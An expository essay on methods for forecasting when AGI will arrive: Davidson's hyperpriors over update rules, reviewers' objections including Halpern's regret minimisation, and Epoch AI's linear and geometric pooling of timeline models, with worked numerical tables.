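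A forecaster can also work backward from a forecast to the weights it implies. Alexander, for example, gives 75% by 2045. If the trends alone would justify 95% and an outside view like Davidson's gives about 10%, his forecast implies a weight of about 24% on the outside view. (The 95% and 10% are rough, and the two men define AGI differently.) If the trends justify only 85%, the weight drops to about 13%. A forecaster who meant to weight the two views equally, but finds that the forecast implies only 13% for the outside view, has to change either the forecast or the stated weights.

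## Hyperpriors: letting the years without AGI revise the weights

In 1956, a forecaster could reasonably have given equal weight to an optimistic and a pessimistic view of AGI. Those weights now need revising, because AGI had a good chance of arriving by now only under the optimistic view. Davidson revises them with a hyperprior, a set of starting weights over several update rules. Each update rule is a set of assumptions (a first-trial probability, a start date, a unit of effort and a number of virtual successes) that yields a probability of AGI for every year. As years pass without AGI, weight shifts away from the rules that made its arrival by then likely.

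### The calculation

The forecaster takes four steps:

1. Give each rule a weight for how plausible it would have seemed in 1956.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability that the rule gave to there being no AGI so far.
3. Divide the results by their total, so that the weights add up to 100% again.
4. Average the rules' forecasts using the new weights.

Davidson favors first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100. We can compare two rules, one at each end of that range, that both count yearly trials from 1956 and use one virtual success. By the formula for a run of failures, the chance of no AGI in the 64 years to 2020 was 99/163 under the 1/100 rule and 999/1063 under the 1/1000 rule.

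| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Product | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 50% | 0.607 | 0.304 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 50% | 0.940 | 0.470 | 61% | 1.5% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.774, gives the new weights. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.39 × 8.9% + 0.61 × 1.5%, or 4.4%. With the weights still at 50% each, it would be 5.2%.

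The same answer follows from what the forecaster believed in 1956. Averaging the two rules' 1956 forecasts gave a 77.4% chance of no AGI by 2020 and a 73.9% chance of none by 2036. The difference, about 3.4 percentage points, is the probability that AGI arrives between those years. Dividing it by 77.4% gives 4.4%, the chance of AGI by 2036 if there is none by 2020. The new weights are therefore what the old weights already implied for a world without AGI in 2020.

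The first step is hard because nobody choosing weights today can forget the last seventy years. Someone who gives the 1/100 rule little weight because under it AGI should have arrived by now, and then applies the second step, counts the same failures twice. In the example, starting from 39% instead of 50% would cut the rule's weight to 29%.

### Why the weights can't stay fixed

Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through an example with a red button. God has flipped a coin. If it landed heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before anyone presses the button, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. Suppose the first press makes no sound. Silence is much more likely after tails, so the probability of heads drops from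 50% to about 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press drops to about 14%. Someone who kept the probability of heads at 50% would be ignoring the evidence from the first press.

A second example shows that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Alex gives 50% weight to the rule that each press of a button has an even chance of making a sound, and 50% to the rule that the button never makes one. He therefore believes there is a 50% chance that the button will ever make a sound. But if he never revises the weights, he gives each press a 25% chance, so the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, which is higher than the chance he gives to the button ever making a sound.

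He can lose money this way. By his own figures, he should be willing to buy a ticket for 57 cents that pays a dollar if any of the first three presses makes a sound, and to sell one for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the button ever makes a sound. If he makes both trades, he loses at least seven cents whatever the button does. Revising the weights after each silent press removes the problem. The weight on the first rule falls to a third after one silent press and to a fifth after two, so the chance of a sound in three presses is about 44%, below the 50% chance that the button ever makes one.

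The same contradiction appears in forecasts of AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives fixed equal weights to 1/100 and 1/1000. Averaging the two rules' probabilities of AGI by 2020 gives 22.6%, but averaging their chances for each year and then combining the years gives 24.4%. For 2021 to 2036, the two methods differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Fixed weights therefore do little practical harm in this example, though the harm grows with the length of the period and the difference between the rules.

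### Averaging the first-trial probabilities instead

One shortcut is to average 1/100 and 1/1000 first and work with a single rule. The arithmetic mean is about 1/182, which gives a 6.1% chance of AGI by 2036. The geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers' product) is about 1/316, which gives 4.0%.

The arithmetic mean and the hyperprior both give AGI a 1 in 182 chance in 1957. After 64 years without AGI, the yearly chance has fallen to 1 in 246 under the arithmetic mean, but to 1 in 337 under the hyperprior. Each failure lowers the hyperprior's forecast in two ways, because each rule reduces its own yearly chance and weight also shifts to the rule with the lower chance. Davidson noticed that this makes the total effect of failure larger than he had intended when he chose the number of virtual successes, but found that raising that number by only about 0.2 could compensate.

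The geometric mean comes close to 4.4% by accident. For rules of 1/10 and 1/100 it gives about 14%, while the hyperprior gives 10%.

### How far the weights move

Davidson tried several sets of rules, with equal starting weights in each:

| First-trial probabilities | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, revised weights | Weights in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 0.82% | 0.80% | 49%, 51% |
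| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 5.2% | 4.4% | 39%, 61% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 13% | 10% | 17%, 83% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 9.5% | 5.4% | 7.4%, 36%, 56% |

The revision matters most when one of the rules is very optimistic. If two rules are both pessimistic, AGI was unlikely to arrive by 2020 under either, so its absence hardly distinguishes them. Even a very long wait would not eliminate the 1/100 rule in favor of the 1/1000 rule, because each failure also lowers the 1/100 rule's estimate of the chance of AGI. Its weight levels off at about 9%.

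A hyperprior can also spread weight across rules that measure effort in different units. In another set of calculations, Davidson began with equal weights on two rules, one counting calendar years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and the other counting either researchers or computation. When the second rule counted researchers, with the field growing by 11% a year, its weight fell from 50% to 44%, and the forecast for 2036 barely changed (6.1% with fixed weights, 5.9% with revised ones). When the second rule treated every 4% or so of extra computation as a trial, there had been so many trials by 2020 that AGI should probably have arrived already. Its weight therefore fell to 23%, and the forecast dropped from 13% to 8.3%.

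One rule, based on the computation in the evolution of the brain, gained weight because it starts counting failures not long before 2020 and so had very few. Its weight rose to 55%, and the forecast rose from 13% to 14%.

A late start date can therefore reduce how much the evidence counts against an optimistic rule. If the 1/100 rule starts in 2000 instead of 1956, only twenty failures count against it, and it keeps 47% of the weight against the 1/1000 rule. The combined forecast is then 6.4% instead of 4.4%. There may be good reasons for a late start, such as the lack of powerful enough computers before then. But people who pick the date today know that AGI did not arrive earlier, and they can easily find a reason not to count the early failures. The choice of start date deserves at least as much scrutiny as the starting weights.

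### Giving some weight to impossibility

All of these rules imply that somebody will build AGI eventually, provided that effort keeps growing. A forecaster who doubts this can add a rule under which AGI is impossible. That rule gives a probability of 1 to every year without AGI, so it never loses weight to the others. Davidson gave it a starting weight of 20% and the other 80% to one ordinary rule:

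| First-trial probability of the other rule | Weight on impossibility in 2020 | AGI by 2036 with the impossibility rule | AGI by 2036 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Under the 1/300 rule, the chance of no AGI by 2020 is 299/363, or 0.824, and the weight on impossibility becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.824), which is 23%. Under the 1/10 rule, the chance is 9/73, or 0.123, and the same calculation gives 67%. Impossibility would have overtaken the 1/10 rule after 27 years of failure, in 1983, but would need 897 years to overtake the 1/300 rule.

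The third column rises and then falls. Past a certain point, the more optimistic someone was about AGI in 1956, the less optimistic they are now, because the failures since then are so surprising to them that the best explanation is that AGI is impossible. Davidson did not believe that 64 years of failure could justify such a large change of mind. He took this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

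The 67% also depends on the list having no other hypotheses. If the forecaster starts with 20% on impossibility, 40% on 1/10 and 40% on 1/1000, impossibility ends up with only 32%, because the 1/1000 rule explains the failures almost as well. Most of the apparent evidence for impossibility was evidence that AGI is hard to build. A forecaster should include some pessimistic rules before drawing conclusions from the weight on impossibility.

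Davidson thinks the starting weight on AGI being impossible should be fairly small, since most experts consider AGI feasible and human beings show that general intelligence can exist. He would give more weight to the impossibility of turning lead into gold. His weight for AGI also covers a less extreme view, that AGI takes so many independent steps that a century of work had almost no chance of completing them. He thinks it is reasonable to allow for this view but not to be confident in it.

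### Davidson's three mixtures

Davidson used this method for his final low, central and high forecasts.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of weight on late start dates | None | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
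| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Spending on the largest system in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central mixture splits its 30% weight on computation among three rules. The rule based on evolution, the only one that starts late, gets half. A rule based on the computation in a human lifetime gets a third, and one based on the relative value of computers and researchers gets the rest.

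Davidson set the weights on the three units of effort and on impossibility by intuition. He took the first-trial probabilities from reference classes that he also chose and interpreted by judgment. The growth rates are based partly on data, mainly counts of published papers, but he had to assume how long the growth would last. The spending figures are forecasts. The method itself supplies only the revision for the absence of AGI, which has little effect in these mixtures.

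The revision changes the weights least in the low mixture. The chance of no AGI by 2020 was 0.94 under the calendar rule, 0.90 under the researcher rule, and 1 under impossibility. Starting weights of 50%, 30% and 20% therefore become about 50%, 29% and 21%. The central mixture hardly depends on the revision either. Before introducing the hyperprior, Davidson gave years, researchers and computation a third of the weight each, which also came to about 8%.

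If a forecast for AGI started low, it barely changes in response to the decades of failed attempts that people often cite as evidence that AGI must be far off. Under the 1/1000 rule, the chance of AGI over the next sixteen years is 1.6% before any failures and 1.5% after 64. Someone who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% is therefore relying almost entirely on having thought from the start that it was extremely hard. Davidson concludes that the failures up to 2020 are a reason not to go much above 15% for 2036, but that they cannot justify going below 5%. Going lower requires either a low first-trial probability or evidence from outside the model, such as a judgment that current systems are nowhere near AGI.

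The low and high mixtures each combine several choices that push in the same direction, and they are not the ends of a statistical confidence interval. Davidson calls both quite extreme but still considers them reasonable bounds. He encourages people who disagree to enter their own weights in an online tool.

### Why the forecast falls while AI improves

Suppose 2026 ends without AGI. The two-rule example then has 70 failures instead of 64, and ten years left until the end of 2036 instead of sixteen. The chance of getting this far without AGI is 99/169 (0.586) under the 1/100 rule and 999/1069 (0.935) under the 1/1000 rule, so equal starting weights become 38.5% and 61.5%. The chances of AGI in the remaining ten years are 10/179 (5.6%) and 10/1079 (0.9%). Their weighted average is 2.7%, down from 4.4%.

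Nearly all of that drop comes from the six years that have passed. The chance of AGI arriving in the next year has fallen only slightly, from 1 in 337 at the start of 2021 to 1 in 352 at the start of 2027.

Oddly, the probability has fallen even though AI systems now finish far longer tasks than they could in 2020. The calculation would still give exactly 2.7% if they had not improved since then, because Davidson's imaginary person in isolation cannot tell a near miss from a year in which nothing happened.

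Davidson lists this among the method's weaknesses. In 2021, he thought it made the forecasts for the next few years too high, because the model could not take into account that the best systems were far less capable than AGI. The same weakness can now make the forecasts too low.

Counting trials by researchers or computation helps only a little, because rapid growth then adds more trials, and each one without AGI is still a failure. Davidson points out that success attracts people and money, so growth in the number of researchers is itself a sign that earlier research went well. He adds that none of his definitions of a trial captures this.

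To use news of partial progress, the forecaster would need each rule to give probabilities for milestones along the way, such as an AI that can do a day's programming by the end of 2026. If the milestone was reached, the forecaster could then move weight toward the rules that had made it likely. Davidson's rules give no such probabilities, so the forecaster has to adjust for this evidence after the rules have produced a forecast. Moving from 2.7% to even odds would take evidence about 36 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

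### The reviewers' objections

The report came with three academic reviews, all of which questioned what its final number means. Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) first criticizes mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions instead of stating them at the beginning. His main worry was the shape of the distribution. The trial model makes AGI most likely at the start and less likely every year after that. If the true distribution peaks somewhere in the middle, the model will be least accurate in the early part, which is where forecasts for 2036 come from. Hanson would rather have used the model for medians.

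The medians are also a problem because they depend heavily on the number of virtual successes. The error is modest for lumps that come from AGI needing several steps. In the two-breakthrough model, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was 84.6%, compared with 82.4% for a single step at 1/300, so the weights would be almost the same.

However, a sharper lump makes a large difference. Suppose one rule says that AGI is certain to arrive between 2021 and 2060, with each year equally likely. The years before 2021 don't count against this rule, because it gave AGI no chance of arriving then. If it and the ordinary 1/300 rule start with equal weights, the lump ends up with 55% of the weight and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 24%. Davidson would answer that nobody in 1956 had grounds for singling out those forty years. That seems right for his imaginary person in isolation, but people who know how AI works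 may have such grounds. Updating the hyperprior can't settle whether they do, because it only lowers the weight of rules that gave AGI a chance of arriving in years that have already passed.

Alan Hájek, who had argued that the reference class problem affects every view of probability, reviewed the report with Jeremy Strasser. They objected to Davidson's stating one version of his central estimate as 7.3%. The decimal place makes the figure look far more exact than the judgments behind it, and they wanted at least a wider range. They also suggested that no single number may be acceptable. On that view, the right attitude to AGI by 2036 is a spread of probabilities, and picking any one number within it goes beyond the evidence.

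The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the logician George Boole, who in 1854 already doubted that the strength of an expectation could be measured on a numerical scale. The entry also describes several ways to model belief without exact probabilities. Davidson's published report gives its central estimate as about 8%, which avoids the decimal place but doesn't answer Boole's doubt.

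### Halpern's alternative: minimizing regret

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist and the third reviewer, thought Davidson's number was as reasonable as any other, but he disagreed with the aim of producing a single number. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, yet a person should be much more confident about the first. Merging the update rules hides the same difference, because someone who is sure of a rule that gives 4.4% can report the same number as someone who is torn between 8.9% and 1.5%.

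Halpern would keep the rules separate and revise their weights with evidence, as with a hyperprior, but would use the weights differently when making a decision. The usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which requires only the merged probability. Halpern prefers to minimize weighted regret, where regret is the gap between an option's value and the value the best option would have had. For each option, the decision maker calculates the regret under every rule, multiplies it by that rule's weight, and takes the largest result. The best option is the one whose largest result is smallest. As evidence comes to favor one rule over all the others, this method approaches the usual one.

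Davidson replied with a toy example about whether to invest in AI safety research, with these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in safety | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Five rules have equal weight. AGI is far away under four of them and near under the fifth. Investing yields 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, so its expected value is 3/5. Not investing always yields 1, so it has the higher expected value. Minimizing the worst regret favors investing instead. Investing when AGI is far away yields 0 instead of 1, a regret of 1, while not investing when AGI is near yields 1 instead of 3, a regret of 2. The weights don't affect this comparison.

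Davidson concluded that Halpern's method is more cautious when the stakes are very high on one reasonable view. He agreed that merging the rules is appropriate only for people who maximize expected value. But he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and comparing decision methods would have required listing possible actions and their payoffs if AGI arrived at different dates.

The example also reveals a difficulty with the alternative. Suppose that the four rules that put AGI far away are so similar that they should count as one, with four fifths of the weight. The weighted regret of investing is now 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, while that of not investing is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. The advice switches to not investing, although nobody has changed their mind about AGI. Expected value gives the same answer either way. Forecasters who use several reference classes often disagree about which ones are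 really the same class, so a method whose advice depends on how they divide the list has a serious drawback. (With only two rules and two options, the methods always agree.)

This doesn't refute Halpern's criticism that the merged number leaves out how unsure the forecaster is, but it does mean that his remedy adds a new judgment call. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* likewise treats it as an open question which approach leads to better decisions, even if imprecise probabilities represent ambiguity better.

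Halpern also suspected that Davidson had left out important factors. A government hostile to AI research might come to power, or one country might attack another that seemed close to a breakthrough. He guessed that ten smart people could think of many more. A hyperprior divides weight only among the rules on its list, and the weights add up to 100% no matter how many good rules are missing. Davidson accepted the point and said people should treat his results as one perspective on when AGI will arrive.

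### Acting on the whole range

A forecaster can keep more of the uncertainty without adopting Halpern's method. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that people should plan for the full range of dates on which transformative AI might arrive, not for a single best guess. As an example, he calculated in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. Someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two-in-three chance of being unprepared.

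Ord warns against two responses to this kind of uncertainty. One is to pick a convenient date because the experts can't rule it out, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which may not happen until it is too late to do much.

Ord also applies this spread to slow projects, such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI roughly a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who heard only that AI might transform the world within five years could easily abandon the book.

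These are ordinary expected-value calculations, so they work equally well with a merged forecast or separate rules. They support reporting a probability for each period, which the two-rule example can provide, but they give no reason to prefer minimizing regret. The separate rules matter for learning. A person who is certain of one rule and a person who is torn between two may agree about 2036 today, but the second should change their forecast more when new evidence favors one of the rules. A forecaster who publishes only the 4.4% leaves out the 39% and 61% weights needed to make that change.

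## Averaging the forecasts of different models

Davidson could use Bayes' theorem to revise the weights on his update rules because each rule gave a probability of AGI for every year. Many forecasts don't share a form like this. Cotra's model is about computation, Erdil's is about economic growth, and a third is about simulating a whole brain, but a forecaster can still average the probabilities they imply for AGI arriving by a given year.

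There are two common ways to average the forecasts of different models. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. A geometric pool averages the logarithms of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converts the result back into a probability. For two equally weighted forecasts of 10% and 1%, the linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric pool about 3.2%.

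### Epoch AI's two averages

Epoch AI's 2022–23 review included five forecasts from explicit models and five that were people's overall judgments: a survey of 738 AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, and the personal views of Cotra and Karnofsky.

Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted the forecasts in each group. For a model, they judged how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. For a person or group, they judged how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question, meaning that events given a 70% chance would happen about 70% of the time. Epoch AI then averaged the eight sets of weights.

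Most of the forecasts covered only a few dates, so Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each one. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for waiting times, with at most one peak and a long tail to the right. The fit supplies a probability for every year, but Epoch AI warned that it would misrepresent some forecasters' beliefs. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted the curve to only the last two figures, and the resulting curve gives 24% by 2030. A gamma distribution also implies that AGI will eventually arrive, so it can't represent Davidson's view that AGI might be impossible.

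It combined the models with a linear pool, on the grounds that each starts from different assumptions:

P(AGI) = P(model 1 is right) × P(AGI if model 1 is right) + P(model 2 is right) × P(AGI if model 2 is right) + …

The staff's weights replace the probabilities that each model is right. People's overall judgments don't fit this formula, because they are not rival theories of how AI develops. Karnofsky, for example, drew on several of the models to reach his own view. For these judgments, Epoch AI used a geometric pool, which it considered the best practice for combining what different forecasters know.

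### Where the 2050 figure comes from

The linear pool for 2050 is easy to check by hand:

| Model | Probability by 2050 | Average weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, computation | 47% | 0.50 | 23.5 |
| Davidson, update rules | 11% | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Erdil, phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Median Group, insights | 8% | 0.03 | 0.2 |
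| Linear pool | | 1.00 | 28.9 |

The total is about 29%. Epoch AI's own figure is 27%, because it read the probabilities off the fitted curves. (Its printed weights also differ slightly from the averages of the staff's answers, which would give 30%.)

The geometric pool uses odds of 0.89 for Cotra's model, 0.12 for Davidson's, 0.33 for brain emulation and 0.087 for each of the other two. The weighted average of their natural logarithms is −1.14, which corresponds to odds of 0.32, or a probability of 24%.

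Cotra's model contributes about four fifths of the 29%, so the result depends mostly on how much the staff trusted it. Respondent 3 gave it a weight of 0.83, which leads to 41% by 2050. Respondent 5 gave it 0.14 and put most of the weight on outside-view models, which leads to 16%. The other six respondents' weights lead to forecasts between 25% and 38%.

Keeping only the three outside-view models, with the same relative weights, gives about 10% for 2050. Any other weighting of those three would give a similar result, since their forecasts range only from 8% to 11%. Changing the relative weights of economic history and AI insights could move the 2050 figure by a percentage point or two, while shifting a tenth of the total weight from the outside-view models to Cotra's moves it by nearly four points.

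The choice of pool matters less here than the weights. The two pools differ by five percentage points in 2050 but are nearly the same in 2030 (about 6% each) and 2100 (51% each). For the people's forecasts, both pools give 57% by 2050.

Yet Epoch AI found its combined dates more sensitive to the method of averaging than to the weights, probably because the models disagree most about the distant future. Suppose one model gives a 99.9% chance that AGI will have arrived by some remote year, and another gives 40%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 70% and the geometric pool 96%. A linear pool keeps the long tail of its slowest model, and in Epoch AI's version the probability doesn't reach 90% until the year 3022. The choice of pool therefore greatly affects the date by which AGI is 90% likely, but has much less effect on the probability of AGI by 2050.

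### The case for each pool

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, defends the linear pool with the same argument as Epoch AI. If one model is roughly right and the forecaster has no idea which, the sensible probability is the average of the models' probabilities. The post also points out that geometric pooling can break a basic rule of probability. The table shows this for Cotra's and Davidson's models, weighted equally, with the geometric pool applied to each period separately.

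| Period | Cotra | Davidson | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 47% | 11% | 29% | 24.9% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 31% | 9% | 20% | 17.4% |
| Later or never | 22% | 80% | 51% | 51.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

The three periods cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Rescaling the last column fixes the total but raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 24.9% to 26.5%. This increase comes only from splitting the years after 2050 into two periods, not from any new evidence about 2050.

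The main argument for the geometric pool is that a forecaster can update on new evidence before or after pooling and get the same result. Suppose the two models put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 47% and 11%, and then something happens that is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. The geometric pool rises from 25% to 50% in either order. With a linear pool, the order matters. Pooling first gives 29%, which the evidence raises to 55%, while updating first gives 73% and 27%, which average to 50%.

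Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, consider this kind of consistency important. They hold that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure for representing a group's opinions, but not as a good way to use the group's evidence.

That criticism is weaker when the weights are probabilities that a model is right, because the evidence should then change the weights as well. Cotra's model gave the new evidence a higher probability than Davidson's did, so its weight rises from 50% to 61%. Averaging 73% and 27% with the new weights gives 55%, the same as pooling first and then updating. The linear pool is inconsistent only if the forecaster doesn't update the weights, which was also the problem with fixed weights on update rules.

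A geometric pool does not treat each forecast as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two experts with independent evidence each lower it to 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Together that makes 9 to 1, so the probability should be 10%, but an arithmetic or geometric pool would leave it at 25%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities when people have private information, and geometric pooling when their information is shared.

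The geometric pool gives more weight than the linear pool to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric pool gives about 1 in 20 million. But one overconfident forecaster can also ruin a geometric pool. If nine forecasters give AGI a 30% chance and a tenth gives it one in a billion, the geometric pool falls to about 5%, while the linear pool stays at 27%.

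The geometric pool has done better than the linear pool in tests on people's forecasts. Ville Satopää and colleagues found that it beat both the linear pool and the median on 69 geopolitical questions, with answers from 1,300 forecasters. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, the geometric pool's average Brier score was 0.116, against 0.122 for the linear pool (lower is better). Both pools gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weights mattered more than the choice of pool here too.

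One reason may be that extreme forecasts often come from better-informed people. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watched the same events but stopped watching at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme probabilities, and the geometric pool usually did better. This reason doesn't apply to Epoch AI's models. The Median Group's model gives a low probability for 2050 because of its assumptions about insights, not because its builders had seen later news. Epoch AI's decision to use different pools for models and people therefore seems right, provided the models really are rivals.

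### When none of the models is right

Bayesian model averaging is a formal version of the linear pool. *Bayesian Model Averaging* explains that analysts usually choose one model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident. With model averaging, they keep several models and weight each by the probability that it is the correct one, given the data. Davidson's hyperprior weights update rules in the same way.

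Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is correct. *Moving Beyond Bayes* (Wheatcroft, 2016) calls this model perfect. With enough data, nearly all the weight goes to the model that fits best, even if it is wrong and barely better than the others. Suppose two models classify 100 cases, one with 95% accuracy and the other with 94%. On a standard assumption about errors, the first is 17 times as likely to be correct. If they started with equal weights, the first now has about 94% of the total weight because of one extra correct answer.

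*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) illustrates the problem with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle serves as a model of the class. A majority vote among the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging shifts its weight toward the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls as data accumulate. Minka recommends applying Bayes' theorem to combinations of models, so that a majority vote is one of the candidates.

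In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011) tested this idea on 50 sets of classification problems. Their models were ten decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. Each tree could have a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which made 59,049 possible combinations. They then weighted each combination by how well it explained the data.

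| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.6% |
| A single decision tree | 82.4% |
| Equal votes (bagging) | 82.8% |
| Boosting | 83.6% |
| Averaging over combinations | 83.9% |
| Averaging over combinations, with weights sampled at random | 84.0% |

Bayesian model averaging did worse than using one tree. Averaging over combinations was clearly better, but its lead over boosting, an older method that concentrates on the hardest cases, was not statistically significant. When Monteith and colleagues built a problem in which one component was exactly right, Bayesian model averaging had a much lower error than equal votes (0.006 against 0.071), as the theory predicts.

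Forecasters of AGI can't copy the experiment, because they have no resolved AGI forecasts from which to learn the best combination. The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to reweight the models as AI progresses. Even if all five are wrong, the one that best fits recent events might soon get nearly all the weight. Its better fit would be a good reason to trust it more than the other four, but not to trust it almost completely.

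### Rivals, routes and requirements

Averaging also assumes that the models compete with one another, but brain emulation and machine learning are better seen as two routes to AGI. If machine learning has a 47% chance of producing AGI by 2050, brain emulation has a 25% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%. An average of the two would be below 47%, even though adding a second route shouldn't make AGI less likely. Epoch AI recognized that brain emulation isn't necessary for transformative AI, but doubted that the routes are independent, since success with machine learning would weaken the incentive to emulate brains.

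Two models can also describe separate requirements for AGI. Suppose AGI requires both the computation in Cotra's model (47% by 2050) and the insights in the Median Group's (8%). The chance of having both by 2050 is at most 8%, or about 4% if the two are independent. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so it cannot represent either of these situations.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to put each operation in its proper place. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI, with software that can take probability estimates. It grew out of an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The part on timing, which Daniel Eth (2021) presented in *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, estimates the arrival of machines that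 can do almost all economically relevant mental work. It has three branches:

- specific routes, such as deep learning, simulated evolution and brain emulation
- comparisons with earlier developments
- trends in automation and in the subfields of AI

Within the first branch, a route succeeds only when all its requirements, including hardware and software, are in place, and the earliest successful route gives the date. Because the estimated dates are uncertain, choosing the earliest route tends to make the result too early, while waiting for the last requirement tends to make it too late. The project didn't know which bias was larger.

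The second branch adapts Davidson's method to two reference classes. For ambitious projects, it uses nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer as a rough example, which gives two successes in about 88 years of effort, or 2.3% a year. For transformative events, it uses the farming and industrial revolutions, which give about 0.7% a year. After allowing for the years without success, these rates fall to 0.9% and 0.3% for 2022. The same rule gives a 21% and an 8% chance of AGI by 2050. The project called its list of ambitious projects dubious, understandably, since removing cancer would more than double the starting rate.

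The project combined the three branches with a linear pool. The software ran the model many times, each time picking one branch at random with a probability equal to its weight. Each run therefore relied on a single guide, such as history or the engineering details, rather than a mix. The project planned to base the weights on how well each kind of forecasting had worked for other technologies, which is a better basis than the general trust that Epoch AI's staff expressed. It also let people lower the probability of very early dates if they thought AI would already be causing more disruption if AGI were close.

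Some forecasters prefer to average only outside views, using many of them and weighting each by relevance, and then adjust the result for anything they leave out. Advice on LessWrong suggests this as a way out of reference class tennis. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. If they have just eaten a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, they should adjust the forecast, because none of those sources reflects it. The advice also suggests saying "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

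AGI may need a very large adjustment, unlike the restaurant, which needs only a small one. Moving from the outside-view models' 10% by 2050 to the 57% of Epoch AI's human forecasters requires evidence that is about twelve times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Averaging the outside views first at least shows how large that adjustment is. Scott Alexander worked in the opposite order in *My AI Opinions*. He started from current trends, considered what might slow them, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028 or a lack of training data at the top of the human range, and then adjusted for the outside view.

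### Shared evidence and different events

The weights can look reasonable even when several forecasts rely on the same evidence. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns against counting the arguments for a position, because their assumptions almost always overlap. Epoch AI's five models also overlap, since Davidson's and Erdil's both draw on the two economic revolutions, and Davidson's rules based on biology use the same comparisons as Cotra's model.

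With equal weights, the five models give an average probability of 20% for AGI by 2050. Adding a slightly altered version of Cotra's model, with the same 47% forecast and an equal weight, would raise the average to 24% without any new evidence. Grouping the two versions so that they share one weight prevents this, as it does for overlapping reference classes. Partial overlap, as between Davidson's mixture and Cotra's model, is harder to handle. It is probably best to split the mixture into its components, group its biological rules with Cotra's model, and weight the groups.

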